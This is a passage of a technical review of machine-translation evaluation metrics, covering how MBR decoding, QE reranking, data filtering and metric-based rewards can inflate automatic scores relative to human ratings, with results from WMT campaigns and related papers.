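No one seems to have published a repeat of the count on newer metrics. The nearest evidence is in *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, where Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023) reran the search for better translations on the same 150 sentences with COMET-22 and COMETKiwi. When they combined two metrics, they weighted them equally.

| Fitness | BLEU | BLEURT | UniTE | New texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
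| None (most probable output) | 30.1 | 0.707 | 0.301 | 0% |
| COMET-20 | 29.7 | 0.712 | 0.336 | 51% |
| COMET-20 and COMET-QE | 25.1 | 0.705 | 0.372 | 86% |
| COMET-22 | 29.8 | 0.714 | 0.344 | 49% |
| COMET-22 and COMETKiwi | 31.7 | 0.731 | 0.406 | 57% |

With the 2020 pair, BLEU fell by 5 points and BLEURT fell slightly, while all three held-out metrics rose with the 2022 pair. Results were similar on a second set of 150 sentences, from WMT's 2022 news test, where BLEU fell from 44.9 to 36.4 with the older pair but only to 43.6 with the newer one. Jon and colleagues suggest that the newer models may be better at penalising invented content and unexpected words.

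COMET-22 alone did hardly better than COMET-20 alone, so most of the improvement appeared only when the fitness function included a reference-free metric. This suggests that COMETKiwi is harder to fool than COMET-QE, which would fit the earlier finding that COMET-QE was the weaker of the 2020 models. But Jon and colleagues did not report a search on COMETKiwi alone, which would test this directly. Their results are also averages rather than counts of sentences.

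The team entered a version of the search in WMT's 2023 competition, using a combination of COMET-22, COMETKiwi, BLEU and chrF as the fitness function. According to Jon, human raters scored the searched translations slightly higher than the originals for both English–Czech and Czech–Ukrainian, but the differences were not significant. The search produced 22% of the final English–Czech sentences and 35% of the Czech–Ukrainian ones. The rest were unchanged candidates from the translation models, so the ratings are only a weak test of the edited texts. They suggest that a search on a mixture of newer metrics does no obvious harm, at least in these two language pairs.

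Jon and Bojar later adapted the method to find faults by adding the held-out metric's score to the fitness with a small negative weight. The search then targets disagreement directly instead of producing it as a side effect. Jon reports that the version aimed at BLEURT overwhelmingly produced words that do not exist in English, taken from errors in the word list. A count of disagreements made this way would probably be higher than the 2023 figures and could not be compared with them. Such a count would still be useful for current metrics, since some still overrate very poor texts. For example, *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that XCOMET gave untranslated copies of the source an average score of 82%.

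## Choosing the best-scoring candidate, and what human raters say, 2022 to 2024

Jon and Bojar's program could produce "molluscan stalkier" because it edited texts word by word. Developers who use a metric to improve translations usually only choose among a model's own outputs, by MBR decoding or QE reranking. Three teams paid people to judge whether the chosen translations were better.

### Early gains with BLEURT and COMET

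Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) ran the first large test of MBR decoding with BLEURT in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They trained English–German and German–English models on about 57 million sentence pairs, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence in WMT's 2021 news test, and chose among them with five metrics. One was YiSi, which compares word vectors and is not trained on human ratings. Nine professional translators then marked errors using MQM, where lower totals are better.

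| Translation | MQM, English–German | MQM, German–English | BLEU, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 | 34.7 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 | 34.2 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 | 29.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 1.661 | 0.272 | 25.4 |
| Second human translation | 0.388 | 0.447 | 31.5 |

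From English to German, choosing translations with either version of BLEURT significantly beat beam search. The better version lowered the error total by 0.459, equivalent to one fewer major error in every eleven sentences. With BLEURT 0.2, the BLEU score fell by almost 9 points while the human ratings improved. From German to English, the differences were small, and the human translation came last because it contained critical errors.

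*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* tested COMET on four datasets, two with large models and two with small models trained on little more than 200,000 sentence pairs. Raters scored translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). Besides MBR decoding and plain reranking, the researchers tried a tuned reranker that uses a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the translation model's log-probability. They chose the weights beforehand to raise COMET-20 on separate data. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

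| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET-20 | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

The small models gained 0.11 to 0.22 points from every method except COMET-QE reranking, and the large models gained little. A second round of ratings, using MQM, covered only the large models and showed clear gains for tuned reranking in English–Russian. In English–German, MBR decoding with COMET-20 raised the COMET-20 score from 0.580 to 0.636 but produced more major errors than beam search (161 against 139).

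### Failures in the same experiments

Reranking with COMET-QE raised the COMET-20 score but lowered the human rating on all four datasets. In English–Russian, critical errors rose from 49 to 80. COMET-20 was a poor held-out metric here because it is closely related to COMET-QE.

Freitag and colleagues got the same result on a professional rating scale from 0 to 6. Beam search averaged 4.47, while reranking with COMET-QE averaged 4.05 with the 2020 version and 3.44 with the 2021 version. Some of the translations that reranking chose were unrelated to the source. The researchers suspect this happened because a reranker doesn't compare the samples with one another. The poor ratings are also consistent with the results of the genetic search, in which COMET-QE was the easiest metric to fool.

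MBR decoding also failed when the translation model was weak. With a model a quarter of the size, BLEURT 0.2 rose from 69.7 under beam search to 70.5 under MBR decoding, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the large model, MBR decoding had raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67. A weak model produces both bad candidates and bad pseudo-references, so Freitag and colleagues separated the two effects by taking candidates from one model and pseudo-references from the other. The large model's candidates scored 76.2 on BLEURT when the small model supplied the pseudo-references. With the roles swapped, the score was 73.0, so bad candidates lowered BLEURT more than bad pseudo-references did.

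This seems to contradict the gains that small models made with COMET-20. The results probably differ because the candidates came from different sources. Freitag and colleagues sampled from the model's whole distribution, which includes many poor translations. The other team had found that such sampling usually did worse than the baseline, and took its small models' candidates from beam search instead. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

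### Gemini, 128 candidates and 17 metrics

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) repeated the test with a much stronger translator, Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 translations of each source and selected among them with each of 17 metrics. The results looked good on automatic metrics. Selecting with MetricX, for example, improved scores on other learned metrics, although chrF fell from 57.2 under greedy decoding to 50.3. The 2021 results had made harmless rewording a plausible explanation for that fall.

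Human raters marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs: English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese to English. The same rater judged all translations of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters do not distort the comparison. Lower scores are better, and a dash means raters did not judge the method on all six pairs.

| Method | All six pairs | English–German | Chinese–English |
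|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 2.52 | 2.42 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 2.38 | 3.15 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 2.32 | 3.05 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | – | 2.74 | 3.04 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi23-XXL | – | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | – | 2.07 | 2.65 |

The raters also judged translations selected with AfriCOMET and IndicCOMET, versions of COMET for African and Indian languages. That makes 24 combinations of a single metric and a language pair. The selected translations were worse on average than those from greedy decoding in 18 of the combinations, and were not significantly better in any.

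Kovacs and colleagues identify four combinations as significantly worse: MetricX for Chinese–English, AfriCOMET-QE for English–Swahili, and both MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET for English–Malayalam. Other learned metrics had rated those translations significantly better than greedy decoding. The published results include two more significantly worse combinations, CometKiwi23-XXL for English–German and XCOMET-XXL for Chinese–English. Among 24 tests at the 5% level, about one would reach significance by chance, so a single result near the threshold means little, but six in the same direction are hard to dismiss.

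XCOMET's result is disappointing because training on synthetic errors seemed to have fixed COMET's weakness with numbers and names. When XCOMET chose among Gemini's samples, the accuracy part of the error total rose from 1.06 to 1.62 in English–German and from 1.72 to 2.44 in Chinese–English. It can evidently detect a wrong detail in an otherwise clean sentence and still do poorly at picking the most faithful of 128 fluent translations.

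The result for MetricX-QE shows that checking with a held-out metric may help little. Across all six language pairs, the translations it chose were significantly worse than those from greedy decoding, yet two XCOMET models, three CometKiwi models and the reference-based MetricX all scored them higher. In such cases, a drop in lexical metrics tends to be the only warning. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) also found that lexical metrics fall whenever a learned metric chooses the translations. But such a drop is hard to interpret, since BLEU fell just as clearly when using BLEURT improved the translations.

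### How "not yet" became "don't have it in stock"

One of the rated Chinese sentences means, roughly, "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." In the sentence before it, a customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." MBR decoding, with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL, chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". This translation reads well, but the source does not mention stock, and the rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy, the equivalent of two major errors.

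Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX is prone to this because it doesn't take the source text as input, so fluent invented content that appears in many samples can score highest. That cannot be the full explanation in this case, because XCOMET does use the source, and both metrics still scored the invented version higher when given the human reference.

Three other metrics scored it low, which is why combining metrics can help. The metrics use different scales, so Kovacs and colleagues combined ranks instead of scores. Each metric ranks all the candidates, and the candidate with the best average rank is chosen. The table applies this method to three of the translations, using the published scores, with ranks in brackets. MetricX and MetricX-QE predict error totals, so lower scores are better.

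| Translation | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not yet" | 0.659 (3) | 0.88 (2) | 0.999 (2) | 0.83 (2) | 0.74 (1) | 2.0 |
| "don't have it in stock yet" | 0.259 (1) | 0.94 (3) | 1.000 (1) | 0.70 (3) | 0.68 (3) | 2.2 |
| "not ready yet" | 0.264 (2) | 0.67 (1) | 0.998 (3) | 0.87 (1) | 0.73 (2) | 1.8 |

The invented version comes last although two of the five metrics rank it first. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences between scores, so XCOMET's lead of 0.001 for the invented version counts as much as CometKiwi's gap of 0.13 against it. In the real experiment, with all 128 candidates, the two rank averages that included lexical metrics picked "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which lost 2 points for fluency and none for accuracy. The greedy translation had lost only 1 point,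 so the ensemble avoided the bad choice but did not improve on the greedy translation.

### What ensembles gained

Rank averaging improved on greedy decoding across the whole evaluation. Kovacs and colleagues also tried two-step versions, which used reranking to cut the candidates to 32 before MBR decoding.

| Ensemble | All six pairs | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
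| None (greedy decoding) | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.74 |
| Rank average, metrics free for commercial use | 1.27 | 1.89 | 2.49 | 1.31 |
| The same without lexical metrics | 1.28 | 1.83 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Two steps, varied metrics | 1.27 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 1.39 |
| Two steps, MetricX-QE and MetricX only | 1.53 | 2.13 | 2.81 | 1.84 |

The drop from 1.52 to 1.27 is highly significant and corresponds to one fewer major error in every 20 segments. English–Malayalam improved a lot, but Chinese–English hardly improved. Leaving out the lexical metrics made almost no difference, so the gain probably came from the variety among the learned metrics.

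The last row supports this. MetricX and its reference-free version are nominally separate metrics, but combining them gained nothing. Kovacs and colleagues argue that each metric is biased towards certain bad translations and that an ensemble helps when those biases differ. Tuned reranking in 2022 also combined several metrics and was more dependable than any single metric in that study. Yan and colleagues stopped the hotel reviews by adding a second metric to BLEURT during training.

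Ensembles also did well on metrics not used for selection. Candidates chosen by a rank average that excluded XCOMET and CometKiwi models scored higher on those models than candidates chosen by any single metric outside the two families. Given the MetricX-QE result, such scores are weak evidence on their own, but here the human ratings agree with them.

The drawback is computing time, since each reference-based metric in the ensemble has to compute 16,384 scores per source. Using more metrics does not always help. The rank average over every available metric scored 2.07 and 2.43 in the two language pairs where raters judged it, which was no clear improvement on the smaller set.

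### Why single metrics stopped helping

Kovacs and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to improvements in translation models. Older models wrote clumsy sentences, and a learned metric could pick out the smoother ones. Gemini's output is already fluent, so there is little fluency left to gain, and the metric's tolerance for inaccuracy becomes apparent.

The error categories fit this fairly well. Over all six language pairs, selection with MetricX left the fluency part of the total almost unchanged (0.29 to 0.30). It cut errors of style, terminology and local convention from 0.43 to 0.30, but raised accuracy errors by more, from 0.80 to 0.98. The 2022 ratings of COMET selection are also consistent with this, showing clear gains for small models and almost none for the strong English–German model.

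The 2021 error counts fit this explanation less well. When BLEURT 0.2 chose the English–German translations, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and awkward style from 66 to 46, as the explanation predicts. But mistranslations also fell, from 70 to 58, and omissions from 18 to 7, so the older gains came from better accuracy as well as smoother wording. A strong baseline can explain why the accuracy gain would shrink, but it less easily explains why accuracy later got worse.

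The metrics also differed, and the 2024 evaluation included no human ratings of translations selected with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues tried to estimate how BLEURT would have done by correlating its scores with the MQM ratings they had. With pseudo-references, BLEURT agreed with the raters better than MetricX in three language pairs and worse in the other three, so there is no reason to expect that it would have done much better. This test is rough because other metrics had already selected the rated translations. COMET-22, the oldest of the single metrics tested on English–German and Chinese–English, stayed closest to greedy decoding on average, slightly better in one pair and slightly worse in the other. Unfamiliar subject matter is a less likely explanation. The WMT 2023 texts included speech transcripts and social media posts, but splitting the ratings by type of text showed no clear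 pattern.

Only one person rated each segment, so nobody else corrected mistakes. The stock example contains one, since the rater accepted "it was not ready yet" but gave another candidate a 5-point accuracy penalty for "it is not yet ready". Averaging over hundreds of segments removes much of this noise, so it matters more for single examples and small differences than for the overall result. A bigger limitation is that every candidate came from one model, now several generations old, with one prompt format and one sampling method. If the explanation is right, single-metric selection should do even worse with today's models, but these ratings cannot confirm that prediction.

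### Repairs inside MBR decoding

Before anyone used BLEURT for MBR decoding, researchers knew that the method tends to reproduce its metric's biases. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, traced its remaining biases in length and word frequency to the metrics used to choose translations. Kovacs and colleagues considered training new metrics on human ratings of selected translations. They judged this costly and doubted that such a metric would work beyond the translation model and selection metric used to produce its training data. They thought adversarial training might be a better approach, but did not try it.

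Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, keep the single metric and change how its scores are averaged. Put the score of candidate i against pseudo-reference j into a table M. Ordinary MBR decoding averages each row and picks the highest. The new method first standardises the table and factorises it:

M = UΣVᵀ

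The diagonal of Σ lists the singular values, which measure how much of the table each underlying pattern accounts for. The method keeps only the k largest, rebuilds an approximate table from them, and then averages the rows as usual. With k = 1, every entry becomes a product σ · aᵢ · bⱼ, where aᵢ belongs to the candidate and bⱼ to the pseudo-reference. Because σ · aᵢ equals the sum of mᵢⱼ · bⱼ over all j, this amounts to MBR decoding with more weight on pseudo-references that follow the dominant pattern.

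Soetedjo and colleagues tested it on English–German with a fairly small translation model, M2M100, using 256 candidates and 256 pseudo-references. These are the results when they used BLEURT to choose the translation.

| Method | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MBR decoding | 53.8 | 23.2 | 75.1 |
| Ordinary MBR | 61.1 | 21.8 | 77.2 |
| k = 1 | 60.1 | 22.3 | 77.3 |
| k = 2 | 61.1 | 22.0 | 77.3 |
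| k = 3 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 77.2 |

With k = 1, the method lowered BLEURT by one point and recovered about 40% of the BLEU that ordinary MBR decoding had lost. Larger values of k brought the results closer to those of ordinary MBR. Selecting with COMET gave much smaller gains, and selecting with BLEU lowered the average of the other metrics at every k tested. In one such case, the method replaced a sound German question about fees and duties with "Muss ich Zölle oder Zölle bezahlen?" ("Do I have to pay duties or duties?").

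The method's main advantage over an ensemble is that it needs no extra metric calls. But all the evidence for it comes from automatic scores, and no rater has compared its choices with ordinary MBR output or with greedy decoding. It removes quirks that appear against only a few pseudo-references. It can't correct COMET's light penalty for a wrong year, because that penalty is light against nearly every pseudo-reference with the right year and so is part of the dominant pattern that the method keeps.

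## How often metrics disagree, and whether a held-out metric is independent, 2025

When MetricX-QE was used to choose among Gemini's translations, six other learned metrics scored the results higher, although human raters found them worse. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues studied why a held-out metric can fail in ordinary development work, where nobody is searching for strange texts. They call the problem metric interference, which occurs when people use the same metric, or related ones, both to build a translation system and to evaluate it. The interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when the metric influences the model's weights, for example when it is used to select the training data.

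The experiments used WMT's 2023 test set for English–German and English–Chinese, in both directions. The figures below are for English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest.

### Filtering training data with a metric

Developers often score a large collection of sentence pairs with a reference-free metric and train only on the highest-scoring ones. Pombal and colleagues made four selections of 80,000 pairs from a pool of 10 million, one at random and the others by taking the top pairs according to COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. They trained Gemma, a small Google language model, on each selection. The selections hardly overlapped, so the three metrics evidently give their highest scores to different translations.

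| Filter | chrF | BLEURT | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 59.7 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 3.78 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.6 | 62.7 | 79.3 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET | 26.1 | 59.1 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 75.3 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 61.9 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 2.66 |

The last two columns come from the reference-based versions of XCOMET and MetricX, whereas the filters used the reference-free versions. Each still gives its best score to the model trained on its own family's selection, so a developer choosing between these two filters would pick whichever matched the metric used to check the results. chrF and BLEURT, which belong to none of the three families, give their best scores to the COMETKiwi-filtered model, but no human evaluation confirmed which filter was best.

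Filtering probably helped, since nearly every metric rated all three filtered models above the random one. Interference in this experiment mostly makes it hard to tell which filter is best.

### Choosing among 20 candidates

For MBR decoding, Pombal and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel, which also developed COMET. They sampled 20 candidates per segment and chose among them with one metric at a time.

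| Method | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.9 | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.5 | 44.0 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 1.42 |

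Choosing translations with COMET-22 improved the scores on COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, but lowered BLEURT slightly and each lexical metric by about four points. In the other three translation directions, the same methods beat greedy decoding on all the learned metrics. Whether the COMET-selected translations score better or worse than the greedy ones thus depends mainly on whether the metric is learned or lexical. Fifty candidates and a model ten times larger led to similar conclusions.

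Averages do not show how many segments are involved, so the team also compared the changes in COMET and chrF segment by segment. As a control, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion-parameter one, using greedy decoding for both. This improves the translations without involving a metric.

| Change | COMET and chrF move in the same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
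| Larger model, greedy decoding | over 70% | under 30% |
| Same model, MBR with COMET-22 | about 63% | about 33% |

COMET and chrF often disagree about a segment even when COMET isn't used for selection, so only a small part of the 33% is due to the selection. The direction of the disagreements changed more, with a larger share coming from segments where COMET rose and chrF fell. Where chrF stayed level, COMET now rose by almost two points on average. Between systems that had not used COMET for selection, a difference of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time, but the team warns against interpreting it that way here.

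chrF also falls when a sound translation is worded differently from the reference, so the 33% is not a rate of adversarial examples either. The 63% is not a success rate because it includes segments where both scores fell, which can happen because the candidate that MBR decoding chooses can still score worse against the human reference. The rates of 38% and 95% under genetic search can't be compared directly with these figures because they used a different held-out metric and a much longer search.

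Selecting translations with BLEURT shifted the relation between COMET and chrF in a similar way, though less strongly. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that interference spreads to related metrics, and note that COMET and BLEURT scores for single segments have a correlation of 0.75. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. COMET's average fell slightly in this run, from 87.2 to 87.1, so it looks inflated only relative to chrF, which fell by more than four points. Harmless rewording could explain part of that gap.

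### What the human scores show

Because human ratings do not depend on wording the way chrF does, the team then used the English–Chinese ratings from WMT 2024. These cover a 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2 system that used COMET for MBR decoding. The team compared translations from Tower, and from GPT-4, which raters liked best in this language pair, with those of four systems that had not used COMET. Tower's translations combined a large COMET lead with a lower human score more often than GPT-4's did.

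COMET therefore overstated Tower's advantage, but MBR decoding may not have been the only reason, because GPT-4 and Tower are different models and Tower's developers had also used metrics to filter its training data. A cleaner test would be to have people rate the same model's outputs with and without MBR decoding, as in the Gemini study.

### A small model of shared errors

A simple model shows how a held-out metric can be misled without taking any part in the selection. Suppose that the optimised metric O and the held-out metric H both measure a translation's true quality Q, plus an error S that they share and an error of their own:

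O = Q + S + A

H = Q + S + B

Suppose the optimized metric O is the sum of translation quality, an error S that it shares with the held-out metric H, and an error of its own. H is the sum of quality, S and a separate error of its own. S might be a bias toward fluent wording that both metrics learned from the same ratings. Assume that quality and the three errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. O then has a variance of 3, and each of its components contributes a third of it. If we select a translation whose O is 3 above average, the expected contribution of each component is 1. H includes both quality and S, so its expected rise is 2, twice the expected improvement in quality.

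Adding more held-out metrics that contain the shared error S does not help, because averaging them removes only their individual errors and the expected rise remains 2. A metric without S would rise by 1, as quality does.

The correlation between O and H does not reveal which situation applies. These are three invented cases, each with O 3 above average.

| Case | Correlation of O and H | Rise in H | Rise in quality |
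|---|---|---|---|
| O and H share an error, as above | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| No shared error, but quality varies more (variance 2) | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Only O contains S, and H is Q + B | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

Metric scores alone cannot distinguish the first two rows, although H is misleading in the first and accurate in the second. The correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT is equally ambiguous, because it could come from shared errors or from both metrics scoring good translations highly. Only human ratings can separate these two explanations. The last row shows why a high correlation with the optimised metric is a poor reason to choose a held-out metric.

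The model is only an illustration, and it cannot explain falling quality, because in it expected quality always rises with O, though only by a third as much. For quality to fall below that of the average candidate, the errors must be related to quality, as when COMET-QE rewarded invented names that made a translation worse.

Quality can fall more easily when compared with greedy decoding, because greedy output can be better than the average sample. Suppose its quality is 1.5 and both metrics score it correctly at 1.5. Replacing it with the selected translation would raise O by 1.5 and H by 0.5 but lower quality by 0.5. Raters found this pattern with MetricX-QE, though nobody has tested whether this is the reason.

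### A fault that three metrics share

A project for WMT's 2026 competition ran into a shared error that is easy to count. Ten of the language pairs had no human references, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes from machine translations. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, most of them with several prompts, and the researchers kept the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX-24 and COMETKiwi.

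A language identification program flagged 154 of the winners as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms in which the program confused Indonesian with Malay. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. XCOMET did not detect the problem either.

Rank averaging had worked well on Gemini's translations, where the metrics overrated different candidates, but it fails when they overrate the same ones. Comparing the top three candidates with one another, using reference-based COMET, still left 87 flagged documents, because candidates in the same wrong language raise one another's scores. Kanojia and colleagues eliminated the flagged documents by adding a penalty separate from the metrics, which subtracted up to three standard deviations from the scores of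 candidates in the wrong language. Without the penalty, their final selection method produced 162 flagged documents but a slightly better average MetricX score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have removed the penalty.

Across almost 80,000 candidate documents, MetricX, XCOMET and COMETKiwi had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with one another. Kanojia and colleagues explain that the metrics agree because they can tell usable translations from broken ones, which is of little help when choosing among good candidates. They then took the translation that raters had scored highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT 2025. On these translations, the correlation with human scores was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for XCOMET and 0.071 for COMETKiwi.

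Such a narrow range of quality would lower any metric's correlation. MetricX's advantage may also come partly from differences between languages, since Estonian and Icelandic had both the lowest human scores and the worst MetricX scores. Even so, the low correlations give little reason to trust these metrics to choose between translations of similar quality.

### Metric-tuned systems at WMT

WMT offers a larger test, because developers enter systems they have tuned with metrics, and human raters then score many of them. In 2024 the organisers' automatic ranking placed Tower, which used COMET to select its translations, first in all 11 language pairs, but the human raters did not. The automatic ranking combined two held-out metrics, MetricX and COMETKiwi, and excluded the COMET model used for selection. One of the two came from a different company, but together they still ranked the system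 too high.

The organisers expected similar problems the next year. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published in August with the automatic results, warned of a possible bias towards systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding. The organisers had also broadened the ranking, AutoRank, to combine five scores from MetricX, XCOMET, COMETKiwi and two language models that rated each translation with a prompt called GEMBA-ESA.

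The human results appeared in November. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that AutoRank had placed Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every human-rated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. But raters gave it the highest score of any machine system only in English–Korean, where it was statistically tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows six of the pairs where AutoRank put it first. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a range marks a statistical tie.

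| Language pair | Human score of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine system | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Tencent had trained the system with a larger version of XCOMET and a GEMBA prompt as rewards, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest may explain the discrepancy. Of AutoRank's five scores, XCOMET and the two GEMBA-ESA scores were closely related to those rewards, COMETKiwi came from the same developers as XCOMET, and only MetricX was from a separate family. The organisers had included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the bias towards reranked systems, but some participants had already used it as a reward.

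The metric-tuned system was still the best constrained entry in ten language pairs. Egyptian Arabic probably exposed another fault in the metrics. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and reference-free metrics with no information about the target language would probably not detect this. GPT-4.1 did far worse on AutoRank in this pair, but raters scored it 77.0.

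Kocmi and colleagues also measured how much AutoRank's metrics disagreed on single paragraphs. For each metric, they divided the systems' translations of a paragraph into ten groups from worst to best. In 24% of about 370,000 cases, a translation's highest and lowest groups were at least six apart. If five metrics sorted translations at random, this would happen in about 74% of cases. The metrics therefore agree more than chance would predict, but a developer can often find one that ranks a translation high and another that ranks it low.

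In response to such problems, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones. It would no longer use automatic scores to decide which systems to drop, and there would be no preliminary automatic ranking.

In the 2026 results, chrF again outperformed older learned metrics at ranking whole systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the organisers' figures for eight language pairs. Agreement with human rankings was 0.890 for chrF, 0.862 for COMET-22, 0.822 for the largest XCOMET and 0.724 for COMETKiwi. On single segments, COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF (0.610 against 0.601). As in 2025, metric tuning is one of several possible reasons.

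The human scores from 2026 also show how much poor selection can lower translation quality. The substitute references that Kanojia and colleagues built matched the strongest systems when the selection had kept a translation from a leading model. Otherwise, they scored up to 17 points lower.

### Language models as the second opinion

General-purpose language models now rank systems better than any of these metrics. In the same WMT figures, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 without using a reference. It also beat COMET-22 on single segments, 0.736 to 0.610. A year earlier, Lavie and colleagues had found that reference-based metrics did better than language models on single segments.

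Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested both kinds of evaluator on a task close to reranking. For each of about 200 English source texts, they took eight translations from different WMT 2025 systems. They then used τ to measure how well each evaluator's ranking agreed with the human scores, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

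| Evaluator | τ, English–Chinese | τ, English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi-23-XXL, the best reference-free metric | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing two translations at a time | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4, comparing two translations at a time | 0.226 | 0.308 |

The metrics were therefore little better than guessing. Noise in the human scores must be part of the reason, since raters' scores correlated at only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian. But the language models were judged against the same noisy scores and did much better. Some of the systems had also used related metrics in training or selection, which makes the test harder for metrics than for a newer language model.

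That advantage may shrink once developers optimise for language models' scores too. Pombal and colleagues chose Chinese–English translations using two older models built for evaluation, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Each model scored its own selection highest, while COMET and chrF scores fell. Selecting with either model also raised the other's score, so using one to check the other would have hidden the problem.

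A language model may also favour text from its own family. The Hunyuan team scores translations with TransRubric, which averages the judgments of two language models, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Under TransRubric, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode ranks first among all systems in *Hy-MT3*, with 94.1. It ranks fourth when GPT-OSS-120B is the evaluator with a GEMBA prompt. The difference suggests such a bias but doesn't establish it, because the top four systems in the second ranking are within 0.6 points of one another and the two methods differ in other ways.

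Some researchers now use a wider range of evaluations. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses COMETKiwi only to choose translations, citing metric interference. It evaluates them with five other metrics, including BLEU and chrF++, and with human raters for English–Japanese. One of the five, XCOMET, comes from the same developers as COMETKiwi.

### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

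Pombal and colleagues also proposed a way to repair the optimised metric's score instead of replacing it. Their method, MintAdjust, works in two steps:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output, and train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics.
2. Apply the regression model to every system under comparison, and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones.

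The method uses a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, and it needs no human ratings. If COMET overrates a translation and the other metrics do not, the predicted score will be lower than the actual COMET score. In the main test, the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its inputs were chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, and it was trained on Tower's greedy translations. These translations are not entirely free of interference because of how Tower's training data was filtered, but training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output gave nearly the same accuracy.

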